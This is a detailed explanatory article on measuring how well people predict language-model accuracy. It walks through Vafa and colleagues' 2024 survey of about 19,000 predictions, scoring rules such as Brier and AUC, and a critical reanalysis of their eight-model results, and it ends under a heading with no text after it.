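# Human predictions of AI performance as a benchmark for deploying language models

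## Why a model's accuracy depends on what people ask it to do

The same language model may draft emails, write code and summarise a doctor's notes. Researchers usually judge it with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and score it by the share it gets right. That score is a good guide to the model's accuracy in use only if people ask it similar questions in similar proportions, and there is little reason to think they do. People tend to give a model the work they expect it to get right and do the rest themselves, so how often it fails them depends partly on what they expect.

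To build a benchmark of human predictions, researchers ask people how likely a model is to answer a question correctly, then compare those predictions with the model's actual answers across many tasks. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) formalized the problem in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* and collected nearly 19,000 such predictions. They illustrate the problem with a business owner who wants a model to answer client emails. No existing benchmark covers that job, and nobody can build one for every job a model might do.

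### Two ways to average the same answers

Let x be a question, f a model, and f(x) the model's answer to x. A grading function t(x, f(x)) equals 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Finally, let p(x) be the share of the test that question x makes up, with all the shares adding to 1. The model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark is then

Σₓ p(x) t(x, f(x))

where Σₓ means "add up over all questions". If a test has 300 equally weighted questions, every p(x) is 1/300 and the sum is just the number of right answers divided by 300.

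Vafa and colleagues set beside this the model's human-deployed performance, its accuracy on the questions people choose to give it:

Σₓ h(x|f) t(x, f(x))

Here h(x|f) is question x's share of everything people give to model f. The only change is that h(x|f), which can differ from one model to the next, replaces p(x), which is the same for every model tested. A more capable model has more 1s in the t column, but people may also give it harder questions, or questions of a kind it happens to be bad at.

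Vafa and colleagues use people's beliefs about a model to explain where h(x|f) comes from. A person's prior belief, b(x|f), is the probability they assign to model f answering x correctly. After they see how f answered another question, x′, their revised probability is the posterior belief, b(x|x′, f). The human generalization function maps the observed answer to the posterior belief. Someone who watches a model solve a college physics problem will probably expect it to solve elementary math problems, but will draw no conclusion about Japanese literature. In the simplest version of the theory, people give the model every question for which their belief exceeds a deployment threshold. Vafa and colleagues offer this as one possible mechanism. It leaves out need, habit and price, which presumably also affect which tasks people choose.

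### A model that can do more and scores lower

In an example with models and topics from Vafa and colleagues, and round numbers chosen only for illustration, two models are tested on 100 questions in each of three topics: arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Model 1 answers all the arithmetic questions correctly and no others. Model 2 answers all the arithmetic and multivariable calculus questions correctly but none of the single-variable ones, which is odd because students normally learn single-variable calculus first. Overall, Model 1 scores 33% and Model 2 scores 67%.

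When people choose the questions, the less capable model can score higher. One user tries Model 1, finds that it fails at anything beyond arithmetic, and gives it only the 100 arithmetic questions, all of which it gets right. Another user tries Model 2, sees it handle arithmetic and some multivariable calculus, and concludes that it can do mathematics. She gives it all 300 questions, and it gets 200 right. Human-deployed performance is 100% for Model 1 and 67% for Model 2, even though Model 2 can answer every question Model 1 can, plus 100 more.

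One objection is that the user of Model 2 gets 200 right answers, while the user of Model 1 gets only 100. Suppose a right answer adds 1 point, a wrong answer subtracts c, and a question that nobody hands over counts as 0. Model 1 then scores 100, and Model 2 scores 200 − 100c. Model 2 is the better tool if c is below 1, but at c = 3 it scores −100, and its user would have been better off without it. The percentages alone do not determine which case applies. They can also be high because people use a model very cautiously, since someone who gives it a single easy sum and never returns has a human-deployed performance of 100%.

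The objection does not apply to the 100c that the user of Model 2 loses, because that loss comes from her mistaken belief about the model. If she had known about the gap, she would have had 200 right answers and no wrong ones, and Model 2 would have beaten Model 1 at any value of c.

The same arithmetic gives a sensible deployment threshold. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer loses c, handing over a question that you believe the model will get right with probability b has an expected value of b − c(1 − b). This is positive when b is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% if c = 1 and 75% if c = 3. Vafa and colleagues include this trade-off when they score models, using a weight, α, for the loss from wrong answers.

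The size of c depends a good deal on whether anyone checks the answer. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) discuss this for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work and still be unacceptable when it acts alone.

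### The general result, and what it leaves open

The mathematics example is one case of a theorem. Say that one model dominates another if it answers correctly every question the other answers correctly, and perhaps more. Call the dominating model S (stronger) and the other W (weaker). In symbols,

{x : t(x, W(x)) = 1} ⊆ {x : t(x, S(x)) = 1}

On a fixed benchmark, S always scores at least as high as W. For each question x, t(x, S(x)) is at least as large as t(x, W(x)). Multiplying both by the same p(x), which is never negative, preserves the inequality, and so does summing over questions. This holds for every choice of p(x).

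The argument fails for human-deployed performance because the questions are no longer weighted the same way for both models. Vafa and colleagues assume only that S gets at least one question z wrong and W gets at least one question z′ right. These must be different questions because S dominates W and so also gets z′ right. If people give S only z and W only z′, then h(z|S) = 1 and h(z′|W) = 1, so the human-deployed performance of S is 0 and that of W is 1.

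The theorem shows that a model that is better on every question can be less accurate in use, but not how often this happens. Vafa and colleagues build the choice distribution adversarially, picking the worst question for S and a good one for W. Real users would have to be remarkably unlucky to send a strong model only the question it fails. Anyone free to choose h(x|f) can give any score from 0 to 1 to any model that gets some questions right and others wrong. Data on people's actual choices are needed to establish whether a model that is better on every question is usually more accurate in use.

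Reversals seem most likely where a model's abilities are uneven and users cannot see the unevenness. This unevenness is commonly called "jaggedness", meaning that a model does well on one task and badly on another that looks much the same. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) works out the economics of this situation. Gans compares the model to a bridge whose pylons are the things it knows, with planks between them that sag more the longer they are. Suppose spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate, so the average span is 5 metres. A person walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. That is too long for someone who can tolerate an average of 6 metres, even though the simple average of 5 makes the bridge look safe. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and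 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones.

Gans's walker, however, takes tasks as they come rather than choosing them based on his beliefs. The discrepancy arises because the inspector counted spans instead of metres. A benchmark that sampled tasks at the rate users meet them would also give 6.8, so this part of the argument supports more representative tests. Human predictions become relevant when the walker can see the pylons. He can then cross the short spans and avoid the long ones, so a bridge that was not worth the risk becomes useful even though no one has improved it.

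### How to grade a prediction

If people's beliefs about a model matter this much, researchers need a way to tell accurate beliefs from inaccurate ones. Forecasters, especially weather forecasters, developed most of the tools for this long ago.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed success rates. Suppose a person gives 60 questions a 90% chance of a correct answer, and the model gets 45 of them right, or 75%. The person gives another 40 questions a 50% chance, and the model gets 20 right, or 50%. This person is calibrated at 50% and overconfident at 90%. A standard summary, which Rabanser and colleagues use for agents, averages the gaps between stated and observed rates, weighting each by its share of the questions. Perfect calibration scores zero, and this person scores 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

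Discrimination is how well predictions separate successes from failures. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a person gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Ties count as half. For example, suppose a person gave 90%, 80% and 40% to three questions the model got right, and 60% and 30% to two it got wrong. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and she ranked five of them correctly, missing only the 40% against the 60%. Her AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

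Only the order of the probabilities affects the AUC. If she halved all five, it would still be 0.83, but with a deployment threshold of 50% she would hand over no questions instead of three. *Perioperative risk scores*, a review of tools for predicting complications of surgery, warns that the AUC does not describe performance at particular thresholds.

A single score can reflect both qualities. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed one for the US Weather Bureau, where he worried that forecasters would "hedge" to please whatever system graded them. In its modern form for yes-or-no events, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 or 0. A belief of 80% costs 0.04 if the model is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, and lower is better. (Brier's original version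 adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" and so comes out twice as large.)

The Brier score discourages hedging because it is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her true belief, and as strictly proper if every other report does worse. Suppose a forecaster believes that a model has a 70% chance of being right. If she reports 70%, her expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Lower scores are better, and she would expect 0.30 if she reported 100% and 0.25 if she reported 50%, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

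Under a simpler rule, a forecaster's score is her stated probability that the model is right if it is right, and 1 minus that probability if it is wrong. If she believes the probability is 0.7, reporting it honestly averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while falsely claiming to be certain that the model is right averages 0.70. Linear rules like this look natural but reward exaggeration. The score that Vafa and colleagues use for language models is also linear in belief.

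The measures can disagree. Suppose three people predict Model 2's results on the 300 questions in the mathematics example, of which it gets 200 right.

| Stated probability of a correct answer | Calibration error | AUC | Brier score | Handed over at a 50% threshold | Handed over at an 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every question | 0.23 | 0.5 | 0.28 | all 300 | all 300 |
| 67% for every question | 0 | 0.5 | 0.22 | all 300 | none |
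| 60% for arithmetic and multivariable calculus, 30% for single-variable calculus | 0.37 | 1 | 0.14 | the 200 it gets right | none |

The person who says 67% for every question is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which questions the model will miss. The person in the bottom row has the worst calibration but the best Brier score. With a threshold of 50%, he gives the model exactly the questions it will answer correctly. If mistakes were serious enough to call for a threshold of 80%, he would never use the model, because he is underconfident.

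Calibration can improve without discrimination improving in real data too, at least when models predict their own success. Rabanser and colleagues had agents built on 15 models rate their confidence after each task. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination had generally improved on simulated customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant work, where it was worse in some of the newest models.

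Brier scores also need care when the predictions are about different models. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations, because some things are easier to predict than others. If a model gets 99% of questions right, anyone who says "99%" every time gets a Brier score of about 0.01 without knowing which answers are wrong. Comparing each score with that of a constant forecast on the same questions helps account for this. Brier made this comparison in his original paper for ten forecasts of rain. They scored 0.19 on his scale, which gives values twice as large as the one used above. It rained three times out of ten, so a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42.

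## A survey of 19,000 predictions across 79 tasks

Vafa and colleagues collected people's predictions with an online survey. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had responded to a different question, and then gave a second estimate. To find out whether people's beliefs about models were right, they separately put questions from the same pool to eight real models.

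### The questions and the people

The survey used questions from two existing benchmarks so that each question would have a single correct answer that a program could check. It included all 57 tasks in Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), which covers academic subjects such as mathematics and literature and practical ones such as law and business. The other 22 tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set meant to be difficult for language models. In one of them, the model has to work out where each player on a soccer team ends up after several swaps.

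Vafa and colleagues left out six tasks that they thought people would struggle to understand, including word sorting and a bracket-matching task called Dyck languages. They also dropped every question longer than 750 characters, which left 16,347 questions. The length limit kept the survey manageable but excluded anything like a contract or a long email thread. The survey also could not have included the client emails that motivated the work, because an email has no single correct reply.

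The respondents were English speakers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They had to pass two comprehension checks and could take the survey only once. Each person judged 15 pairs of questions for $2.50. The median time was 12 minutes, or $12.50 an hour and at most 48 seconds per pair. In that time, respondents had to read two questions, some at college level, and state two probabilities.

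Respondents received flat pay, so careful ones earned no more than careless ones. Paying them by a proper scoring rule would have rewarded thinking harder. Flat pay gives nobody a reason to exaggerate, so inattention is the more likely problem. The easiest response for someone in a hurry is to repeat their first number, which then appears in the data as an unchanged belief.

### One item from start to finish

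One pair of questions in the data covers immunology and ice hockey. The respondent first reads a multiple-choice question about a special feature of adaptive immunity and estimates the chance that a language model will answer it correctly. If she says 70%, that is her prior belief, b(x|f).

The survey then shows her how the model responded to a different question, x′, which asks whether "Aleksander Barkov passed the puck" is a plausible sentence. (It is, since Barkov plays ice hockey.) The model gets this right, and she gives a new estimate for the immunology question. This is her posterior belief, b(x|x′, f), and the quantity of interest is the difference between the two:

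Δ(x|x′, f) = b(x|x′, f) − b(x|f)

If she says 70% again, Δ is 0. If she decides that a model that understands ice hockey probably knows some biology too, and says 75%, Δ is 0.05.

Respondents know that the answers come from a language model but not which one, so it could be GPT-4 or something much weaker. Researchers can therefore compare one set of beliefs with the results of any number of models. But f in b(x|f) is then whatever the respondent imagines a typical language model to be. Someone who uses a particular product every day presumably has more specific beliefs about it, which the survey cannot measure.

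The main dataset contains no predictions about people. MIT's announcement of the research, *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), describes participants as judging "a person or LLM", but that is true only of a small additional study on two tasks.

In some rounds, Vafa and colleagues also asked respondents to explain their answers. One wrote, "This question is just math, it should know", and another, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question". A third concluded that the model "doesn't get confused easily", a judgement about the model as a whole that could affect beliefs about how it would perform in any subject.

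### Why most pairs changed nothing

In a pilot, Vafa and colleagues paired questions at random and found that most pairs did not change people's beliefs, so they call the human generalization function "sparse". Most random pairs are of questions from different tasks. If the 79 tasks were equally large, only about 1 in 79 pairs would come from the same task. In the other pairs, a respondent might learn that a model can answer a question about a TV sitcom and then have to say whether this changes their belief about its arithmetic.

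A rational respondent might still change her mind a little. Suppose she thinks the model is equally likely to be strong, getting 80% of all questions right, or weak, getting 40% right. She then gives it a 60% chance of answering any question correctly. One right answer raises the probability that the model is strong from 1/2 to 2/3, so her estimate for every other question should rise to 67%, whatever the subject. One wrong answer lowers that probability to 1/4 and her estimate to 50%.

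Respondents may have left many beliefs unchanged because they treat subjects as separate, or because they were already fairly sure how good language models are in general. They may also have ignored small changes or been in a hurry. The survey doesn't show which of these explanations apply.

People seem to draw broader conclusions about a system after longer experience with it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that users formed one overall impression of an AI system and carried it from task to task, including to tasks where the system was less reliable. A single answer from an unnamed model may be too little to create that kind of impression. If so, the sparsity Vafa and colleagues found applies more to first encounters than to regular use.

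### Seven rounds of looking for pairs that matter

The 16,347 questions form about 267 million ordered pairs, most of which would show no change in people's beliefs. Vafa and colleagues therefore used a bandit method, which uses the results so far to decide what to sample next. They divided the survey into seven stages. After each one, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict from the text of two questions whether people's beliefs would change. They took most of the next stage's pairs from the top 10% of BERT's predictions and the rest from elsewhere, in case BERT had missed pairs that change beliefs. BERT got better at finding these pairs with each stage.

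The seven stages produced 18,480 responses, equivalent to about 1,230 people answering 15 pairs each. The first stage, before BERT influenced the selection of pairs, accounts for 8,805 of these, so nearly half the training data come from random pairs. The later stages contain far more belief changes than random pairs would, so the share of changed beliefs in the whole dataset is not a reliable estimate of how often people change their minds.

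A final stage produced the test set of 492 pairs. At least eight people judged each pair, and Vafa and colleagues used the majority response as the correct label. The reported total of 18,972 counts each test pair once, in addition to the 18,480 individual responses. Counting every response to the test pairs brings the total to more than 22,000.

Vafa and colleagues wanted about half the test pairs to change beliefs, so they drew two thirds of the pairs from the top 1% of the sampler's ranking and one third from the bottom 1%. The majority's belief changed for 43% of the pairs.

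### Can a program predict when people change their minds?

Vafa and colleagues then turned the data into a benchmark task. Given two questions and whether the model got the first one right, a program has to predict whether a person's belief about the second will change. A change of any size in either direction counts, so a move from 70% to 71% is treated the same as a move from 70% to 10%. This leaves out much of what matters for deployment, including which side of the deployment threshold the belief is now on.

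The paper compares eight predictors by AUC, which measures how well each one separates pairs that changed people's beliefs from pairs that did not. A high AUC means that people's reactions are predictable, even if their beliefs are wrong.

| Predictor | AUC, all pairs | AUC after a right answer | AUC after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the first answer was right | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
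| The same, plus whether both questions are from one task | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Numerical summaries of the text, with a standard classifier | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| BERT, trained on the survey | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Llama-2 7B, trained on the survey | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Llama-2 13B, trained on the survey | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-3.5, shown ten examples | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4, shown ten examples | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

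Two yes-or-no facts, without the wording of the questions, are enough to give an AUC of 0.69. BERT, which uses the wording, reaches 0.81. The wording presumably helps because people see connections between tasks as well as within them. In one example from Vafa and colleagues, BERT predicts that a wrong answer about chemistry will very likely change people's beliefs about a question on metabolism.

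Knowing whether two questions come from the same task helps much more after a right answer (0.68) than after a wrong one (0.56). People may take a right answer as a sign that the model knows that subject, but generalize more widely from a mistake.

Vafa and colleagues also report the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule that penalises confident errors heavily. Lower scores are better, and BERT scores 0.59. A constant forecast of 43%, the actual share of pairs for which beliefs changed, would score 0.68. BERT's advantage over this forecast is clear but looks more modest than its AUC might suggest. GPT-4 (0.79) and GPT-3.5 (0.91) do worse than the constant forecast.

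Vafa and colleagues conclude that some of the information needed to predict human generalization appears to be lost as language models get larger, though they say better prompts might help. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size, because BERT learned from 18,480 responses and GPT-4 saw ten. Vafa and colleagues also had no access to GPT-4's probabilities, so they sampled five yes-or-no answers and averaged them. The average can take only six values, and the resulting ties make it harder to rank pairs.

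The prompt may also be flawed. The example that Vafa and colleagues print, from the training of the Llama models, states that the model answered the first question correctly, then asks about confidence "after seeing it answered Question 1 incorrectly". This mistake may appear only in the printed example. If the real prompts contained it too, it would probably have hurt GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 most, since they had to work out what the prompt meant from only ten similar examples.

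Comparing only the models trained on the survey is fairer, and their results are mixed on whether larger models do better. The larger Llama-2 model beats the smaller one. BERT beats both, but its lead over Llama-2 13B is 0.025, and with 492 test pairs the standard error of an AUC near 0.81 is about 0.02. BERT's score also comes from averaging five separately trained copies.

### What the 0.81 would be on ordinary pairs

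The AUC of 0.81 was measured only on pairs that the sampler's BERT had ranked in its top or bottom 1%. These were the clearest cases for the predictor, so the score may overstate how well it would do on ordinary pairs.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a predictor sorts pairs into low, middle and high groups, and beliefs change in 10%, 30% and 60% of the pairs in those groups, respectively. Its AUC is 0.77 on a test with equal numbers of low and high pairs and none from the middle, but 0.61 on a random sample with 80% of pairs in the middle and 10% in each of the other groups, even though the predictor is equally good in both cases.

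The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of BERT's score the selection could explain. Of the 492 pairs, 328 came from the top of the ranking and 164 from the bottom, and about 212 changed beliefs. If all 212 came from the top, a predictor using only which end each pair came from would have an AUC of 0.79. If a tenth of them came from the bottom, its AUC would be 0.71. So most of BERT's advantage over chance could come from telling the two extremes apart, even if it could barely rank pairs within either group.

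BERT was often wrong even when it was most confident. Of the 328 pairs from the top 1%, at most 212 (65%) changed the majority's belief.

The selection probably also favours BERT over its rivals, though this is less clear. BERT's earlier predictions determined which pairs counted as extreme, and a test built from Llama-2's most confident predictions might have put Llama-2 first. But pairs reach the top 1% partly because BERT overrates them, and these mistakes count against BERT while a different model might avoid them. A random test set would show whether the selection favours BERT. The first stage had already collected 8,805 responses to random pairs, so setting some aside would have taken little extra work, though the labels would have been noisier with only one response per pair.

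Majority labels probably raise the AUC as well. People who see the same pair may react differently, and taking the majority of eight or more responses removes much of this variation. Predicting one user's conclusion is harder. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that they study human generalization in the aggregate and that it may differ from person to person.

The results for single tasks rest on too few pairs to interpret. Vafa and colleagues report an AUC of 1.00 for generalizing from high school psychology and 0.08 for generalizing from a BIG-Bench Hard task about penguins in a table. But 492 pairs across 79 tasks is about six per task, and the breakdown includes any task with at least five. If beliefs changed in two of five pairs, a predictor that ranked the pairs at random would get a perfect AUC one time in ten. With dozens of tasks, chance alone would likely produce some perfect scores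 and some very low ones.

### Mistakes change more minds than successes

Vafa and colleagues used BERT to estimate how people react to right and wrong answers in general. They drew 10,000 random pairs of questions and ran BERT on each pair twice, once as if the model had answered the first question correctly and once as if it had answered incorrectly. The average predicted chance of a belief change was 0.32 after a right answer and 0.46 after a wrong one. Both runs used the same pairs, so differences between the questions cannot explain the gap.

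Both numbers are BERT's predictions, so any errors BERT makes on ordinary pairs affect them. Vafa and colleagues report the same pattern in the training data, so its direction is more certain than its size.

The asymmetry could reflect a bias against machines, but it could also arise because mistakes surprised respondents more than right answers did. In the earlier example of the strong and weak models, a respondent with a prior belief of 60% should raise it by 7 points after a right answer and lower it by 10 after a wrong one. If respondents tend not to report small changes, they will report more changes after mistakes, even if their reasoning is sound. This explanation works only if they expected the model to succeed more often than not.

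The difficulty of the questions could also contribute. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a basic question about colour followed by a hard question about chemistry. Getting the colour question right shows almost nothing about a model's ability in chemistry, but getting it wrong gives people a good reason to doubt that ability. They stress that this is their interpretation of particular examples and does not hold universally. MIT makes the stronger claim that people tended to think performance on simple questions had little bearing on performance on complex ones, though in the colour example this applies only when the model answers the simple question correctly.

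### What happened to the data

Vafa and colleagues say they released all the survey data, and they link to a public GitHub repository. According to MIT, they hoped others would use the dataset as a benchmark for comparing language models. Anyone who does so needs to know which stage each response came from, because only the first stage gives an unweighted picture of how people generalize.

Published work that reuses the survey is hard to find. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark of how predictable language models' scores are, lists it in its references. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using language models in economics, cites it as evidence of "anthropomorphic generalization", the idea that people generalize about models much as they do about humans. The main dataset alone cannot show this because it has no predictions about humans for comparison. The small two-task study is more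 directly relevant.

There are good reasons to collect new data instead. The responses date from 2024 or earlier, and Vafa and colleagues say that the human generalization function may change as people come to understand language models better, and they recommend repeating the survey over time. They also observed people's reactions to only one answer at a time. Reactions to several answers might follow from these by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, but only under assumptions that they did not test.

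Researchers can also study other ways for people to learn what a model can do. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), people predicted a model's failures before and after a lesson on the kinds of question it tends to get wrong. On moral scenarios, a topic also in the 2024 survey, they predicted failure for 16 questions before the lesson and only 3 after. The paper suggests that they had learned that the model does well on questions "related to sociology" and mistakenly put the moral scenarios in that category.

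## How eight language models scored against people's expectations

Vafa and colleagues put questions from the survey's pool to eight language models and compared the results with what people would be likely to expect. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, came first when right and wrong answers counted equally and last when wrong answers counted 99 times as much. Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can give people false confidence. The published figures fit another explanation at least as well, which is that the ranking under the heavier penalty comes mostly from how the score is calculated.

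### From a belief to a score

Let y be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be a person's posterior belief that it will. The score for that question is

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

If the model is right, the second term is zero and the score is the belief, b. If the model is wrong, the first term is zero and the score is the disbelief, 1 − b, multiplied by the weight α. A belief of 70% gives a score of 0.7 for a right answer. For a wrong answer, it gives 0.3 when α is 1 and 29.7 when α is 99.

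Vafa and colleagues average this over many pairs of questions, then divide by the average of y + α(1 − y), the highest possible score. The result, weighted generalized accuracy, lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better.

The weight is there because mistakes can be worse than missed opportunities. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a model that gives unsound medical advice, which can do far more harm than one that nobody consults. Each α also corresponds to a deployment threshold. If handing a question over earns 1 when the model is right, and keeping it back earns α when the model would have been wrong, handing over is at least as good when b ≥ α/(1 + α). This is the earlier threshold with α in place of the loss c. An α of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, 9 gives 90%, 19 gives 95% and 99 gives 99%.

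However, the score never applies this threshold. It uses b in place of the yes-or-no decision, as if someone with a belief of 65% handed over 65% of such questions. A user with a threshold of 99% would hand over none of them.

### Where the beliefs came from

Nobody in the main survey stated a belief about GPT-4 or Alpaca by name, and no respondent had seen most of the sampled pairs of questions, so Vafa and colleagues estimated the belief, b. They used BERT, the small model they had trained on the survey, to predict the probability that a person's belief would change after seeing the first answer. When that probability is zero, the estimated belief stays at the prior. Otherwise it moves towards one survey average if the first answer was right and a different one if it was wrong.

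The paper's appendix describes the calculation briefly, and this example follows a natural reading of it. Suppose the prior belief is 62%, and the survey averages are 68% after a right answer and 55% after a wrong one (all three numbers are invented). BERT's average probability of a change was 0.32 after a right answer, so the estimate rises to 0.68 × 62% + 0.32 × 68%, or about 64%. After a wrong answer the probability was 0.46, so the estimate falls to about 59%.

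The only thing about the model being scored that affects these beliefs is whether it got the first question right. If two models both got it right, the belief about the second question is the same for both, even if one is GPT-4 and the other is a much weaker model that got it right by luck.

### The scores

Vafa and colleagues scored each model on the same 500 pairs, drawn at random from the 16,347 questions. The number after most of the model names below is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

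| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Mistral Instruct 7B | 0.517 | 0.393 | 0.387 | 0.384 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.499 | 0.395 | 0.388 | 0.386 |
| StripedHyena Nous 7B | 0.495 | 0.393 | 0.386 | 0.384 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
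| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 has clearly the highest score in the first column, and Alpaca has the lowest. The order is almost exactly reversed in the final column, but the scores there are much closer together. The top and bottom scores differ by only 0.013, compared with 0.103 at the 50% threshold.

Vafa and colleagues take this to mean that larger models can answer more questions but also lead people to overestimate them, overuse them and get worse results. MIT put it more strongly in its announcement, writing that more capable models "tend to perform worse than smaller models in high-stakes situations". There, Ashesh Rambachan, one of the three researchers, says improving models can almost "trick people" into expecting success on related questions.

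Three pairs of questions illustrate the problem. In each pair, people who saw a correct answer to the first question became more confident that the model would get the second right. Llama-2 70B got the first right and the second wrong. It calculated an economic quantity from figures on income and saving, but failed to evaluate ((−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7)), which is −3. It solved a puzzle about Alice, Bob and Claire swapping positions in a soccer match, but failed an almost identical one. It correctly identified what Hume thought morality was based on, but answered incorrectly when asked whether stabbing someone in the heart or taking away a truant son's games was clearly wrong.

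The soccer pair is the most persuasive, because almost anyone would expect a system that solves one such puzzle to solve the next. The examples show that these failures happen, but not how often. They also come from a single model, so they can't show that large models mislead people more than small ones do.

### What a weight of 99 rewards

The reversal is easier to understand if the score is written in terms of three averages. Let q be the share of questions the model gets right, b₁ the average belief on those questions, and b₀ the average belief on the ones it gets wrong. Weighted generalized accuracy is then

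[q·b₁ + α(1 − q)(1 − b₀)] / [q + α(1 − q)]

This score is a weighted average of b₁, people's belief in the right answers, and 1 − b₀, their disbelief in the wrong ones. As α grows, the weight on right answers shrinks and the score approaches 1 − b₀. For a model that gets three quarters of its questions right, right answers carry only 3% of the weight when α is 99, so the score mostly measures how little people trusted the model on the questions it missed.

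Raising α can put a less accurate model ahead of a more accurate one. In an invented example, model A is right 90% of the time, and people give it a 65% chance of being right on every question. Model B is right 60% of the time, and people give it a 60% chance on every question. With α at 1, A scores 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.62 and B scores 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.52. With α at 99, A scores (0.585 + 99 × 0.035)/10.8 = 0.375 and B scores (0.36 + 99 × 0.16)/40.2 = 0.403.

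B scores better than A because people trust it slightly less, and at this weight the score depends almost entirely on distrust. False confidence cannot explain the difference, because people underrate A by 25 percentage points and are exactly right about B's average. Nor can overuse, since nobody with a threshold of 99% would hand a question to either model, and so neither would do any good or harm.

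If people corrected their mistake about A by learning that it was right 90% of the time, and then gave it a 90% chance of being right on every question, A's score with α at 99 would drop from 0.375 to 0.167.

Weighted generalized accuracy is not a proper scoring rule. It is linear in the reported probability b, so the best report is 100% if the chance of success is above the threshold and 0% if it is below. With a threshold of 99%, someone who believes that a model has a 90% chance of being right would do best to report 0%. Someone who reported 50% for everything would score 0.5 in every column of the results and beat all eight models at the three higher thresholds.

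### What people seem to have believed about GPT-4

The published scores are enough to estimate q, b₁ and b₀ for GPT-4, after allowing for what looks like a labelling error. If every column of the results uses the same 500 pairs, Alpaca's scores at 50% and 99% imply a score of at least 0.399 at a 90% threshold for any plausible accuracy, but the published figure is 0.397. The two middle columns fit much better if their thresholds are really 95% and 98%, as in an appendix table where Vafa and colleagues repeat the analysis with a different score.

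With the columns relabelled, GPT-4 was right on about 76% of the questions. The average belief that it would answer correctly was about 0.63, both for the questions it got right and for those it got wrong. Judging by BERT and the survey averages, people underrated GPT-4 by roughly 13 percentage points and could not predict which questions it would get right.

The estimate for Alpaca is less precise because its scores barely change across the last three columns, so rounding affects it more. Its accuracy was between 22% and 49%, and the average belief in it was at least 0.58. So people overrated Alpaca, the model with the best score at the 99% threshold, and underrated GPT-4, the model with the worst. False confidence in larger models would have produced the opposite pattern.

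The companion table provides a check using weighted cross-entropy, a logarithmic score that adds −ln b for each right answer and −α ln(1 − b) for each wrong one. The sum is again divided by the total weight, and lower scores are better. The bottom row of the table below is a calculation for a person who gives the model a 63% chance of being right on every question, when the model is right 76% of the time.

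| Weighted cross-entropy | 50% threshold | 95% threshold | 98% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, reported | 0.788 | 0.929 | 0.936 | 0.938 |
| GPT-4, reported | 0.588 | 0.917 | 0.962 | 0.977 |
| Saying 63% every time, model right 76% of the time | 0.590 | 0.918 | 0.962 | 0.978 |

The last two rows never differ by more than 0.002. For GPT-4, a person who gave the same answer to every question would have scored almost exactly the same as people's estimated beliefs did.

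Vafa and colleagues describe the cross-entropy results as qualitatively similar to the main ones. GPT-4 comes last at 99% in both. In the cross-entropy results, however, it is still the best of the eight models at 95%, where a mistake counts 19 times as much as a right answer, and it falls to second from last at 98%. "High stakes" therefore has to mean close to 99% before the most capable model comes last on either score.

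Cross-entropy is also a proper scoring rule only when α is 1. At higher weights it rewards understating the chance of success, though less crudely than the linear score does. With α at 99 and a 90% chance of success, the best-scoring prediction is 0.9/(0.9 + 99 × 0.1), or about 8%.

The scoring rule is proper only in the 50% column, where GPT-4 scores best by a wide margin and Alpaca scores worst. Predicting 50% for every question would score 0.693 in that column for any model. The estimates of people's beliefs do better than that for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 (0.668) and Mistral Instruct (0.689), but worse for the other five, which include most of the smaller models.

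### Why stronger models would come last anyway

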